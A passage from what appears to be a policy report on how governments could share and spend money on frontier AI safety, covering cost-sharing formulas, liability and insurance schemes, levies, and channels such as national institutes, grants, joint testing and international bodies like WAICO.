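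If countries share the cost in proportion to **GDP**, each pays roughly according to its ability. If the fund mainly prevents economic losses, which are roughly proportional to income, each also pays according to how much the fund protects it. A flat percentage is easy to explain, and the campaigner Mandeep Tiwana recommends one for the UN itself in Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget* (2025). But a poor country pays the same fraction of its income as a rich one, so India and DR Congo pay more than under the UN scale.

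**The UN scale** is the most complete version of the ability-to-pay approach. It starts from national income and discounts the income of countries whose income per head is below the world average. India's income per head is about 80% below that average. The discount is 80% of that gap, or 64%, so 36% of India's income counts. Since India has 3.5% of world GDP, its share comes to about 1.3%, close to its actual rate of 1.106%. The UN uses older income data and also allows for debt. The least developed countries pay at most 0.01% each, which is DR Congo's rate.

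No country pays more than 22%. This cap favours the United States, which has about 26% of world GDP, and the other members cover the difference. China has about 17% of world GDP but pays 20%. Britain also pays more under this key than under any of the other keys, because it is rich and the cap doesn't lower its share.

Dividing the cost by **computing power** comes closest to charging those who create the risk. It favours everyone except the United States, and India would pay about a fortieth of what it would pay by population. The result depends on how analysts measure computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI, puts China's current share at about 11% when measured by electricity use but only 5% by chip performance, because Chinese chips are less efficient. With the other inputs unchanged, a Chinese share of 5% would cut China's contribution from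 $163 million to $61 million and raise America's to $915 million.

The underlying data are also limited. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, up to March 2025, and Epoch AI has since retired the dataset. Newer projections disagree. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses disclosed building plans to project that China will have 5% of AI data-centre power in 2030 and Britain 3%. Europe 2031 projects around 15% for China in 2031. Countries that disclose less would look smaller in the first estimate, so a fund that relied on published plans would reward secrecy.

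Even a perfect count of the AI computing power in each country would partly measure the wrong thing. A cluster in Abu Dhabi may belong to an American company, and five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, and OpenAI used about half of its own in 2025 to serve customers. A better formula for dividing the cost of frontier risk would count only the computing power that developers use to train the most capable models, which would leave Britain and India with almost nothing to pay. Governments would need access to company records to calculate these shares.

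Countries could also copy the climate formula and give equal weight to the UN scale and computing power. The United States would then pay $641 million, China $294 million, Britain $48 million, India $17 million and DR Congo about $0.1 million. This charges the countries where developers work, without requiring poor countries to pay money they don't have. No key in the table is based on profit alone. One based on AI companies' earnings would put even more of the cost on the United States, at least once those companies made money.

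### Charging developers instead of taxpayers

Governments pay all of these bills with taxpayers' money. A government could charge the developers instead. Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, so a levy of 0.1% would cover the whole $1 billion.

One alternative to a levy is **liability**, which makes a company pay for the damage it causes. This gives the company a reason to be careful without a new tax, but only up to the amount it can afford to pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when the damage exceeds that amount. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans a training run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the owners can lose at most $50 billion, so their expected loss is only $5 million. They therefore have a twentieth of the incentive they should have to prevent the damage.

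The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages after smaller accidents that resemble a possible disaster. In a case about the Australian breach, for example, a court could add a sum for the larger loss of control that the breach might have led to. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that juries would be bad at estimating the link between an accident and a possible disaster, and that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

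Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee before each training run based on the estimated risk, which comes to $100 million in the example. The government would promise to cover losses beyond what companies or insurers could pay, as the United States already does in different ways for nuclear power and terrorism. Trout notes that American nuclear fees depended only on a plant's maximum output, so they gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely.

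To price AI risk properly, a government needs to estimate the danger, but developers know more about their models than it does. Trout proposes regularly surveying experts, including developers, and paying them for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If they expect 10% of their colleagues to choose "1 in 10,000" and 30% do, those who chose it earn more. Under certain conditions, this makes honesty the best strategy. Developers would still want lower fees, so most respondents would be independent experts, and officials could leave out a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

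The survey can reward experts for reporting what they really think, but their estimates may still be wrong. If they underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, every fee will be too low by the same factor.

Calling the scheme "insurance" also overstates what it would cover. Trout would use the fees to fund work in the public interest, including safety research. Money spent this way couldn't compensate victims, so taxpayers would still cover a large claim. Trout acknowledges that in the case of extinction, the government would be as unable to pay damages as the company. The fee can then only discourage dangerous training and fund prevention.

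#### Topping up what developers contribute

Part of the fee money would support research projects that developers chose to fund themselves. The government would add to their contributions, *c*, until each project had:

total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If one developer gives a project $4 million, the total is (√4)² = $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The formula, which economists call quadratic financing, favours projects that several companies find useful over projects that serve only one company's interest.

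It also solves the underfunding problem, in theory. One more dollar from a developer raises the total by √total ÷ √*c* dollars, so each developer stops giving when its gain from another dollar of project funding equals √*c* ÷ √total. Across all the developers, these gains add up to 1, the cost of one more dollar of research, which satisfies Samuelson's rule for the companies that take part. Because developers contribute to lower their fees, the result is right for the public only if the fees reflect the full danger.

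The top-ups get expensive quickly. Ten developers giving $1 million each to one project would trigger $90 million in public money, so a $1 billion fund could support only 11 such projects. A company posing as four contributors could turn $4 million into $16 million. Companies could also give to each other's projects to collect the top-ups. Trout says the scheme would need defences against both tactics, more testing and an expiry date.

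### Paying with computing power

Governments could also require developers to spend more of their computing power on safety. That computing power would have to come either from serving customers or from research that makes models more capable. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* for a single company over an 18-month period of rapid progress. At the start, the company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers.

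Suppose a regulator doubles the safety share from 5% to 10%. If the extra 5 percentage points come from customers' share, customers have 11% less computing power until the period ends. If they come from capability research, Gan's equations imply that research slows by about 5% and the period ends roughly 18 days later.

The 18-day delay can hurt customers a lot. When the research is finished, the chips it used may become available to them, and their share of computing power could rise from 45% to 95%. In that case, taking chips from customers earlier does less harm than delaying the research. If the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers, finishing sooner is worth much less, and the chips should come from research instead. Under Gan's central assumptions, taking chips from customers does less harm if they will have more than 63.5% of the computing power once the research is finished.

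That answer depends on how the company uses its chips. Gan cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power is not for serving paying customers. Taking chips from research costs less once research exceeds about 64% of that spending, so Gan concludes that this developer should take them from research. But the 73% may include internal use and safety work, so capability research alone may fall below 64%.

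In the model, moving customers' computing power to safety, mostly early in the period, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers give up services worth about two months of average use. The figures follow from the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. The model also has only one company, so customers who receive less cannot switch to a rival.

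### Who finally pays a levy

A company that writes a cheque to the government may recover much of it from other people. How much depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to a change in price. For a levy on each unit sold in a competitive market:

share paid by users = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

The share of a levy that users pay depends on how much supply and demand respond to price. If a 1% price change alters the quantity supplied by 1.5% and the quantity demanded by 1%, users pay 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1), or 60%, of the levy through higher prices.

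Suppose the United States raises the whole $1 billion from its developers in this way. Users pay $600 million and the companies absorb $400 million. If the companies can deduct that cost from profits taxed at the 21% federal rate, the Treasury loses $84 million and shareholders bear the other $316 million. Assume also that 60% of the users' payments come from abroad and that foreigners own a quarter of the shares.

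| Who pays | In the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Users | $240 million | $360 million |
| Shareholders | $237 million | $79 million |
| Taxpayers | $84 million | $0 |
| **Total** | **$561 million** | **$439 million** |

On these invented but plausible figures, foreigners pay 44% of a levy that looks entirely American. A business in Kinshasa that subscribes to an American model pays the same price increase as one in Chicago, so the levy partly undoes the protection that the UN scale gives poor countries. Charging foreign users may still be fair, since they benefit from both the models and the safety work, but they have no vote on the levy.

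Who bears the cost also depends on the type of levy. Trout's fee applies to each training run, so it doesn't change the cost of answering one more question. A company with strong competitors may be unable to raise its prices soon after paying the fee. Over time the fee would discourage some training, and users would see slower improvement or have less choice.

Gan also points to Jones's question about taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research. Europe 2031 says that chip suppliers are already producing close to their limit. If every country taxed the chips, most of the tax would come out of sellers' profits, because supply is fixed and they could not cut it in response. If only Britain taxed them, sellers could send their chips elsewhere, so British buyers would have to pay more.

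### What governments say they want

At the UN in September 2026, leaders from developing countries mostly asked for a say in the rules. The Straits Times reports that DR Congo's foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to standards they had little part in shaping. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could expose critical systems and leave developing countries dependent on foreign technology and rules. In the General Assembly, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022.

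Tying votes to contributions would therefore give these governments the opposite of what they asked for. DR Congo would pay 0.02% of the five-country fund under the UN scale. If it also had 0.02% of the votes, it would have almost no influence over rules that apply to more than 100 million of its people.

Few developing countries could buy more influence. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, stresses that high public debt leaves limited room for expensive AI policies. Perfil's opinion article *El salto digital* says that wages and debt payments take up to 80% of public spending in many developing economies. AI companies may be adding to the pressure. The Business Times' *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle borrowed $194 billion through bonds in the first half of 2026. It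 warns that this could raise interest rates for governments that need to borrow from the same investors, but doesn't measure the effect.

Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed compulsory risk assessments before release, independent testing and an international agency for frontier AI, according to IPS Journal. The article says such an agency needs a proper budget, but not how countries should divide the cost.

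President Trump has called the risks of AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". His administration still asked Congress for more money for the American testing centre, so it is willing to pay for some work that it controls. But joining a common fund would require it to accept responsibility for a danger that the president says is imaginary.

### When the largest payer refuses

The four keys would lose very different amounts if their largest contributor stayed out.

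| Key | Largest payer | Money left without it | Increase needed from each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | India, $429 million | $571 million | 75% |
| GDP | United States, $526 million | $474 million | 111% |
| UN scale | United States, $467 million | $533 million | 88% |
| Computing power | United States, $815 million | $185 million | 441% |

Population is the only key under which the other countries could easily make up for an American refusal. The United States pays so little under it that they would need to add just 11%. But the population key depends most on India, which has a good reason to refuse. India has about 3.5% of world GDP, so if the fund prevented economic losses in proportion to income, the worldwide benefit would have to exceed $12 billion before India gained more than its $429 million contribution.

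Charging the countries that create the risk, measured by their computing power, fails completely if the United States doesn't take part. China's bill would rise from $163 million to $882 million, and it would be paying mainly to reduce risks from its rival's companies. Dividing the cost by GDP or the UN scale would still raise about half the money without the United States, which is enough for a smaller fund.

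Formal membership doesn't guarantee payment either. The UN General Assembly urges members to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions", but Global Issues reported in October 2025 that the UN's largest contributor, the United States, was also its largest defaulter. As the main penalty under the UN Charter, a country can lose its General Assembly vote once it owes two years' contributions, but even then the United States would keep its Security Council seat and veto.

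Other governments can charge American companies an AI levy on sales in their territory, but the United States could threaten to retaliate, as it did over the global minimum tax on corporations, which covers some of the same companies. Countries agreed in 2021 on a rate of at least 15%, and if a company's home government didn't collect it, others could collect the difference from its local subsidiaries. Trump withdrew American support in January 2025. After the United States threatened retaliatory taxes, the other G7 countries agreed that June to exempt American groups from the main parts of the system. Even if an AI levy survived, the countries that imposed it would pay part of it through higher prices for their own users.

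Liability and last-resort insurance also depend heavily on the developer's host government. Australia can sue an American developer or require it to buy insurance before selling there, but can't collect a fee on a training run in Texas.

The remaining countries might still have reason to continue. China, Britain, India and DR Congo together have about 24% of world GDP. If benefits are proportional to income, they would gain from paying the full $1 billion themselves whenever the work is worth more than about $4.2 billion to the world. If the United States joined them, the threshold would fall to about $2 billion. An American refusal would therefore rule out projects that return between two and four times their cost, but projects with higher returns would still be worth funding.

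## Choosing where the money for global risk goes

A government can fund work on global risk by having its own staff do it, paying people abroad, or contributing to a body that many countries run together. Using its own staff gives it the most control and usually the fastest results. Joint bodies are slower and harder to steer, but they can provide things that no national agency can, such as test results that a rival country will believe.

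### A national institute that publishes its methods

Paying an existing institute to do more is the quickest option, because it already has staff, computers and working relationships with developers. Britain's institute costs about £66 million a year, not counting the October increase. Existing institutes also have the best record of any channel for producing work that other people use. Inspect is the clearest example, and Singapore publishes a similar open toolkit called Project Moonshot.

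A small country doesn't need its own toolkit. It could pay two engineers to add tests in its languages to Inspect, which would cost $700,000 a year at the $350,000 IFP allows for each technical employee. Everyone else who uses Inspect would get the tests too.

This channel's weakness is that one government can quickly change the institute's purpose. In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The United States changed its centre's mandate four months later, and foreigners who relied on either body had no say in the changes.

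A failing institute might keep publishing plenty of material while withholding its most important findings. Officials can check how long it takes to release results and whether it criticises companies from its own country as readily as foreign ones. A drop in outside contributions to Inspect would also be a bad sign, because it could mean that programmers have stopped using the tool.

### Grants across borders

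The Alignment Project funds researchers in any country. The British institute launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million. By February 2026 about £27 million was available, and the first grants went to some 60 projects in eight countries. That averages at most about £450,000 per project, enough for perhaps two researchers for two years. The project also offers recipients computing power and advice from the institute's scientists.

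The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave a figure for only one outside contributor, OpenAI, whose £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. The public partners are Australia's AI Safety Institute and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that receives government money, is also a partner. The other six partners are private funders: Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

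So British taxpayers get more research than they pay for, but some of the money comes from companies whose models the institute tests. The advisory board also has ties to AI companies. Most of its members are academics, but one works at Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. People who understand alignment research often have such ties, and a board that excluded them might choose worse projects. The institute could reduce the problem by publishing who reviewed each proposal and keeping donors out of decisions about work that might embarrass them.

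The department said in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but didn't give its size or a date for the awards. The first grants are too recent to judge the research fairly, so far the project has mainly raised and distributed money. A useful check in 2028 would be to count how many of the 60 teams have produced a method that a developer uses. If none have, a long list of published papers shouldn't count as success.

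Britain took a narrower approach in 2024, when it announced £8.5 million for research on systemic AI safety, meaning the effects of AI on society and the systems it depends on. Applicants had to be based in the UK, although the government encouraged them to work with partners abroad. The rule kept salaries and training in Britain and made the grants easier to supervise, but other countries benefit from the research too. A published finding protects British residents equally well whether it comes from a team in Leeds or one in Toronto, so the rule's only effect on their protection is to stop Britain from funding the Toronto team when that team is better.

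### Joint testing by the institutes

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* notes that the United States promoted the idea. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

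The members have tested models together several times. In the first exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to find out where their methods differed. A larger group then tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The automated graders were also unreliable enough that people had to check their scores.

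In 2025 the network moved on to testing whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Scores depended partly on settings such as how many attempts an agent got, so two honest institutes could report different levels of danger for the same model, which is useful to know for any government that plans to base a rule on a test score.

The exercises cost little. If ten institutes each lend three people for two months, the work takes five person-years and costs about $1.75 million at IFP's rate. Each member pays and directs its own staff, so no finance ministry has to send money abroad.

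But these results mostly concern testing methods. The two models in the language exercise had already been released with open weights, so anyone could have tested them. The network has shown that institutes can agree on how to test a model, but not that they can jointly stop a dangerous one before release. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would give the institutes that larger task. Developers would have to report training runs bigger than any before, and the institutes would do most of the testing for cyber and biological weapons and for loss of control.

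China is not a member of the network and has not agreed in advance to trust its findings. Chinese and Western researchers do work together in other ways. For example, a Beijing institute and a Cambridge researcher led the *Global Framework* report. The network would be failing if members repeated published tests on old models, or if they kept getting different scores and never found out why.

### Shared scientific assessments

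An assessment sets out what researchers already know and how sure they are of it. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report and provides its secretariat through the AI Security Institute, but the report's writers control the text. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates in between because the evidence was changing too fast for an annual publication.

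The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that their term runs from February 2026 to February 2029. In July, the panel presented its first assessment at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, which 170 countries attended. In September, it released a brief on the loss of human control. *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (WAM, 2026) reports that the Secretary-General encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to contribute their expertise.

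The two assessments overlap, but paying for both is reasonable. Britain could stop supporting the safety report in a single budget, whereas the UN panel answers to an assembly of 193 countries. The panel may also be more persuasive to governments that distrust British sponsorship, but it is more exposed to diplomatic pressure. If both groups independently reach the same conclusion, that conclusion is harder to dismiss as one country's view.

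The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives an idea of the cost. Its authors are unpaid. Its trust fund, to which countries contribute voluntarily, spends around 8 million Swiss francs a year on meetings, staff and travel for scientists from poorer countries. When the United States, long the largest donor, stopped paying in 2017, others had to make up the difference.

In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, call for a similar trust fund so that poorer countries can take part in the UN's AI meetings. The two, who led the Geneva discussions on safety, also complain that the scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks, with no formal way for the panel's evidence to reach the negotiations before the next meeting in May 2027. Even an excellent assessment may change nothing if nobody has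 to respond to it. If the panel warns about a danger and no government changes a rule, a budget or a test within a year or two, the next million should probably not go to another assessment.

### Evaluation capacity in poorer countries

A local team can catch dangers that a British tester would probably miss, such as mobile-money fraud in Luganda. It can also warn local banks and understand warnings from abroad.

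Such a team might cost less than it sounds. In an invented example, a country hires ten people at $60,000 each and spends $500,000 on computing and $400,000 on training and visits to other institutes. The total is $1.5 million a year, so Britain's £66 million would pay for about 57 such teams. Ten people could not do what the British institute does and would rely on its methods, but each team would add knowledge that the institute lacks.

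Mills reports an estimate by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, that researchers and developers across Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs. This shortage matters more for testing open-weight models or developing defences than for testing closed models, which run on the developer's own computers. A donor with a small budget could therefore start by funding people and access to models, and rent the chips.

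The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked in February 2026 for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to build basic capacity in developing countries. In September, Mills was still asking whether the fund would receive any capital. The fund would also pay for skills and computing in general, so only part of it would be AI safety spending.

China's training offer may not reduce global risk either. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Divided among about 130 countries, that is seven or eight people per country each year, enough to matter in a small ministry. But China hasn't promised to teach them to test models for danger. Its foreign ministry, quoted in Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*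 (2026), talks mainly about every country's right to develop AI independently. People trained to build AI systems may later become good testers, or they may speed up development without making it safer.

The donor controls the money until it pays for a salary, and after that the host government largely decides what the team does. It may have the team examine a foreign company but not the president's own surveillance system. The most likely failure, though, is that staff leave, because people who can test AI models can earn more elsewhere. If a third of the team leaves every year and nobody replaces them, only about 30% will remain after three years. A donor that counts how many people it trained will miss this, so it should count how many are still doing the work.

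### A joint laboratory

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project modelled on scientific collaborations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and access to advanced models. They would work on technical ways to reduce AI risk, possibly alongside companies' safety teams.

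The argument for a joint laboratory is that some experiments need more computing power than a university can afford, and several countries can share the cost. Members would control the laboratory together, so a government without frontier companies could gain influence over what gets studied.

CERN costs its members more than a billion Swiss francs a year. An AI safety laboratory could start much smaller, but it would need models that belong to companies, whereas CERN owns its accelerators. Ho and colleagues name access to these models as a main obstacle. Companies also have reason to worry about theft, because a thief who broke into a laboratory holding ten developers' best models could steal all of them. Even without a theft, some findings about how a model works could help members build more powerful ones. Keeping the findings secret would reduce this dual-use risk, but it would also remove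 much of the reason for funding the laboratory as a public good.

Ho and colleagues also object that the project might hire its researchers away from companies, where they can influence models before release. Suppose it employs 100 people, 60 of whom come from companies, and the companies replace only 20 of them. The world then gains only 60 safety researchers. At $350,000 each, the payroll for all 100 is $35 million, or about $583,000 per researcher added. Companies might also cut their own safety work because governments now pay for it, which would raise the cost per added researcher.

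Both objections are weaker for research that needs only open-weight models, and for a laboratory that trains new people. A laboratory could begin with such work and ask for access to closed models once it had a record of good security. Belfield suggests a narrower partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. Developers might trust it more, because fewer governments would have access to their models, but China would have good reason to see it as a rival programme.

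No government has built such a laboratory for AI safety, but ITER, the international fusion project that Ho and colleagues also use as a model, shows how one could fail. Its members signed the agreement in 2006 and originally hoped for first operation around 2016, but they now plan to start research in 2034. A safety laboratory that was 18 years late would probably be useless, even if it eventually did everything its founders promised.

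### A standing international body

None of these channels can require a developer to accept inspections, but a standing body backed by a treaty might be able to. People usually compare such a body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of that goes to inspection.

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for something similar. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatures, from leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The signatories want compulsory independent testing before release, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports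 of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Some of the companies also want one, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* reported in June. But the Call pledges no money. It is also not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at its launch. Most known AI computing power is in the United States and China, so the proposed institution's inspectors could not enter most of the places where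 an accident is likely to start.

Funding an AI inspectorate would not ensure that it saw everything it needed to inspect. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and issued reassuring reports, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. An AI inspectorate could fail in the same way if it saw only the models that developers chose to show it, and its budget would look well spent until something went wrong.

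Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on. He would rather have the European Union and the United States enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer attacks, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. Enforcement also costs taxpayers little. Like the treaty, however, it depends on the governments that host the developers. A country like Kenya can't make a training run in California safer by prosecuting the developer, so it made sense for Kenya to sign the Call.

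#### The organisation China started

China has moved faster. Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aim as AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that none of the 29 was in the G7 or the European Union. By August, WAICO had 38 founding members.

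The treaty takes effect after three countries ratify it. *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 10 November 2026) reports that China was the first. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (Klerk.ru, 2026) reports that the treaty took effect the same day, which would require a third country to have ratified it by then.

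According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, possibly adjusted for development and ability to pay. WAICO can also take money from outside governments, companies and individuals if its council approves, and it can earn income from joint projects. The treaty doesn't state a total. China's public offers so far are mostly in kind: the training places, centres for applying AI, and a weather warning system for 30 countries, which is useful for forecasting floods but isn't AI safety spending.

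Each WAICO member has one vote. The council tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of members must be present for a quorum. If all 38 founders join, 26 can hold a meeting and 18 of those 26 can pass a decision, so China could be outvoted. Magliveras worries about the opposite case, in which only three members have ratified and WAICO is in effect a bilateral arrangement.

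Equal votes don't guarantee equal influence, as the Russian scholar Anna Sytnik argues in the newspaper Kommersant. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and the treaty doesn't limit the share of the budget one donor may provide. It also doesn't require a permanent panel of independent scientists or a public register of receipts. Without a register, outsiders might never learn that one donor had taken over. An official considering a contribution should ask for a donor limit, a panel and a register before paying.

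Membership may also hurt a country diplomatically. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. Kazakhstan belongs to both and signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call. Kenya and South Africa, both WAICO signatories, signed the Call too. All three governments evidently don't think they have to choose one camp, and a safety project that both camps accept might start with them.

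WAICO went from China's public proposal to a signing ceremony in about a year, partly because the treaty requires little of its members. WAICO has no power to inspect a model, and members settle disputes by talking. The institution described in the Call would require more of its members, which would make it much more useful for preventing a catastrophe but also much harder to create.

### A short test for a budget official

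Before paying into any of these channels, an official can ask four questions.

1. **What is missing?** A new technique needs one or two strong teams, so an institute or a grant will do. If governments don't believe each other's results, joint testing or a shared assessment fits better. Missing staff call for capacity building. Only a treaty or a host government can supply the right to inspect.
2. **Who has to agree?** Work on unreleased models needs a developer's consent or a law that compels it. A channel with neither should get money for other work.
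3. **Would it happen anyway?** Paying for researchers whom a company already employs adds little.
4. **What would make us stop?** The official should write down a sign of failure and a date before the first payment, and check that the government can still withdraw the rest of the money.

The answers can go into a rough calculation. The table compares three uses of £10 million, with invented figures.

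| Channel | Worldwide benefit if it works | Chance that it works | Share that would not happen anyway | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the national institute | £60 million | 70% | 50% | £21 million |
| Fund research teams abroad | £100 million | 40% | 80% | £32 million |
| Help start an international body | £500 million | 5% | 100% | £25 million |

Delay changes the ranking of these options. If the international body needs five years to begin work, and each year there is a 10% chance that events make it useless, its expected benefit falls to about £15 million (25 × 0.9⁵), less than the institute's. It would overtake the grants again only if its chance of working were about 11% instead of 5%, and nobody can estimate a treaty's prospects that precisely. A government could reasonably put most of the £10 million into grants and spend a few hundred thousand on diplomats and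 lawyers for the treaty, since early negotiations need little money and the government would learn from them whether the 5% was too low.

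## Working through three national budgets

Before it picks a channel, a government has to decide how to split its AI safety budget between shared work and home-only work. Any country can use the same rule to do this. The three countries below and their budgets are invented, so the results show how the inputs interact and aren't advice to any real government.

### The rule

A country has a budget *B*. It spends *y* on shared work and the remaining *B* − *y* on home-only work, while other countries already spend *Y* on shared work. Returns fall as spending rises. A natural logarithm (ln) is a simple way to represent this, because each doubling of spending then adds the same benefit:

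benefit of home-only work = *s* × ln(*B* − *y*)

worldwide benefit of shared work = ln(*Y* + *y*)

The home share, *s*, appears in the first line because a country with 3% of what is at stake in the world has only 3% as much to protect. The government counts its residents' share of the worldwide benefit in full and the rest at *w*, its weight on foreigners. In total it counts a fraction *k*:

*k* = *s* + *w*(1 − *s*)

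It therefore chooses *y* to make *s* × ln(*B* − *y*) + *k* × ln(*Y* + *y*) as large as possible. The last unit spent at home adds *s* ÷ (*B* − *y*), and the last unit spent on shared work adds *k* ÷ (*Y* + *y*). If one of these were larger, the government could gain by moving money towards it, so at the best split they are equal:

*s*(*Y* + *y*) = *k*(*B* − *y*)

Solving for *y* gives the rule:

***y* = (*kB* − *sY*) ÷ (*s* + *k*)**

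If the answer is negative, the country spends nothing on shared work, because it can't take back what others have spent.

The same condition is easier to reason about as a ratio:

(*Y* + *y*) ÷ (*B* − *y*) = *k* ÷ *s*

The left side is the world's total spending on shared work divided by the country's spending on home-only work. A government that gives foreigners no weight has *k* = *s*, so its home share cancels out and it adds to shared work until the two amounts are equal. This gives *y* = (*B* − *Y*) ÷ 2.

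### Three countries

Let the units be millions of dollars a year, and let the others spend 100. The large country's home share is 0.26, roughly America's share of world GDP. The middle-sized country has 0.03, slightly less than Britain, and the small one has 0.001, close to Kenya. For the middle-sized country at *w* = 0.05, *k* is 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0785, so:

*y* = (0.0785 × 200 − 0.03 × 100) ÷ (0.03 + 0.0785) ≈ 117

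| Country | *B* | *s* | *y* at *w* = 0 | *y* at *w* = 0.05 | *y* at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 0.26 | 450 | 487 | 773 |
| Middle-sized | 200 | 0.03 | 50 | 117 | 191 |
| Small | 10 | 0.001 | 0 | 7.9 | 9.9 |

Counting a foreigner at one-twentieth of a resident raises the large country's shared spending by only 8%, but it more than doubles the middle-sized country's and raises the small country's from nothing to most of its budget.

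The difference comes from how much of the benefit each government was ignoring. For every unit of benefit that shared work brings to the large country's residents, it brings about 2.8 units to everyone else. Counting those 2.8 units at one-twentieth of their value adds 14% to the value of shared work. For every unit that reaches the small country's residents, 999 go abroad. Counting those at one-twentieth adds about 50 units to the original one, so shared work is worth about 51 times as much to that government as before.

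The small country's answer would change at a much lower weight. It starts to fund global risk reduction once *k* ÷ *s* exceeds *Y* ÷ *B*, which is 10, and that happens when *w* passes 0.009. A minister who thinks a foreigner counts for a hundredth as much as a resident is above that threshold, with a *w* of 0.01.

A weight of 0.05 puts 7.9 into shared work, though, which few voters would accept. That leaves 2.1 for home-only work, and on these curves each resident loses about 20 times as much protection as they gain from the extra shared work. The split is still justified at *w* = 0.05 because foreigners together gain about 50 times what the residents lose. A government could reasonably set a minimum for home-only work first. If that minimum is 5, it spends 5 on shared work instead of 7.9.

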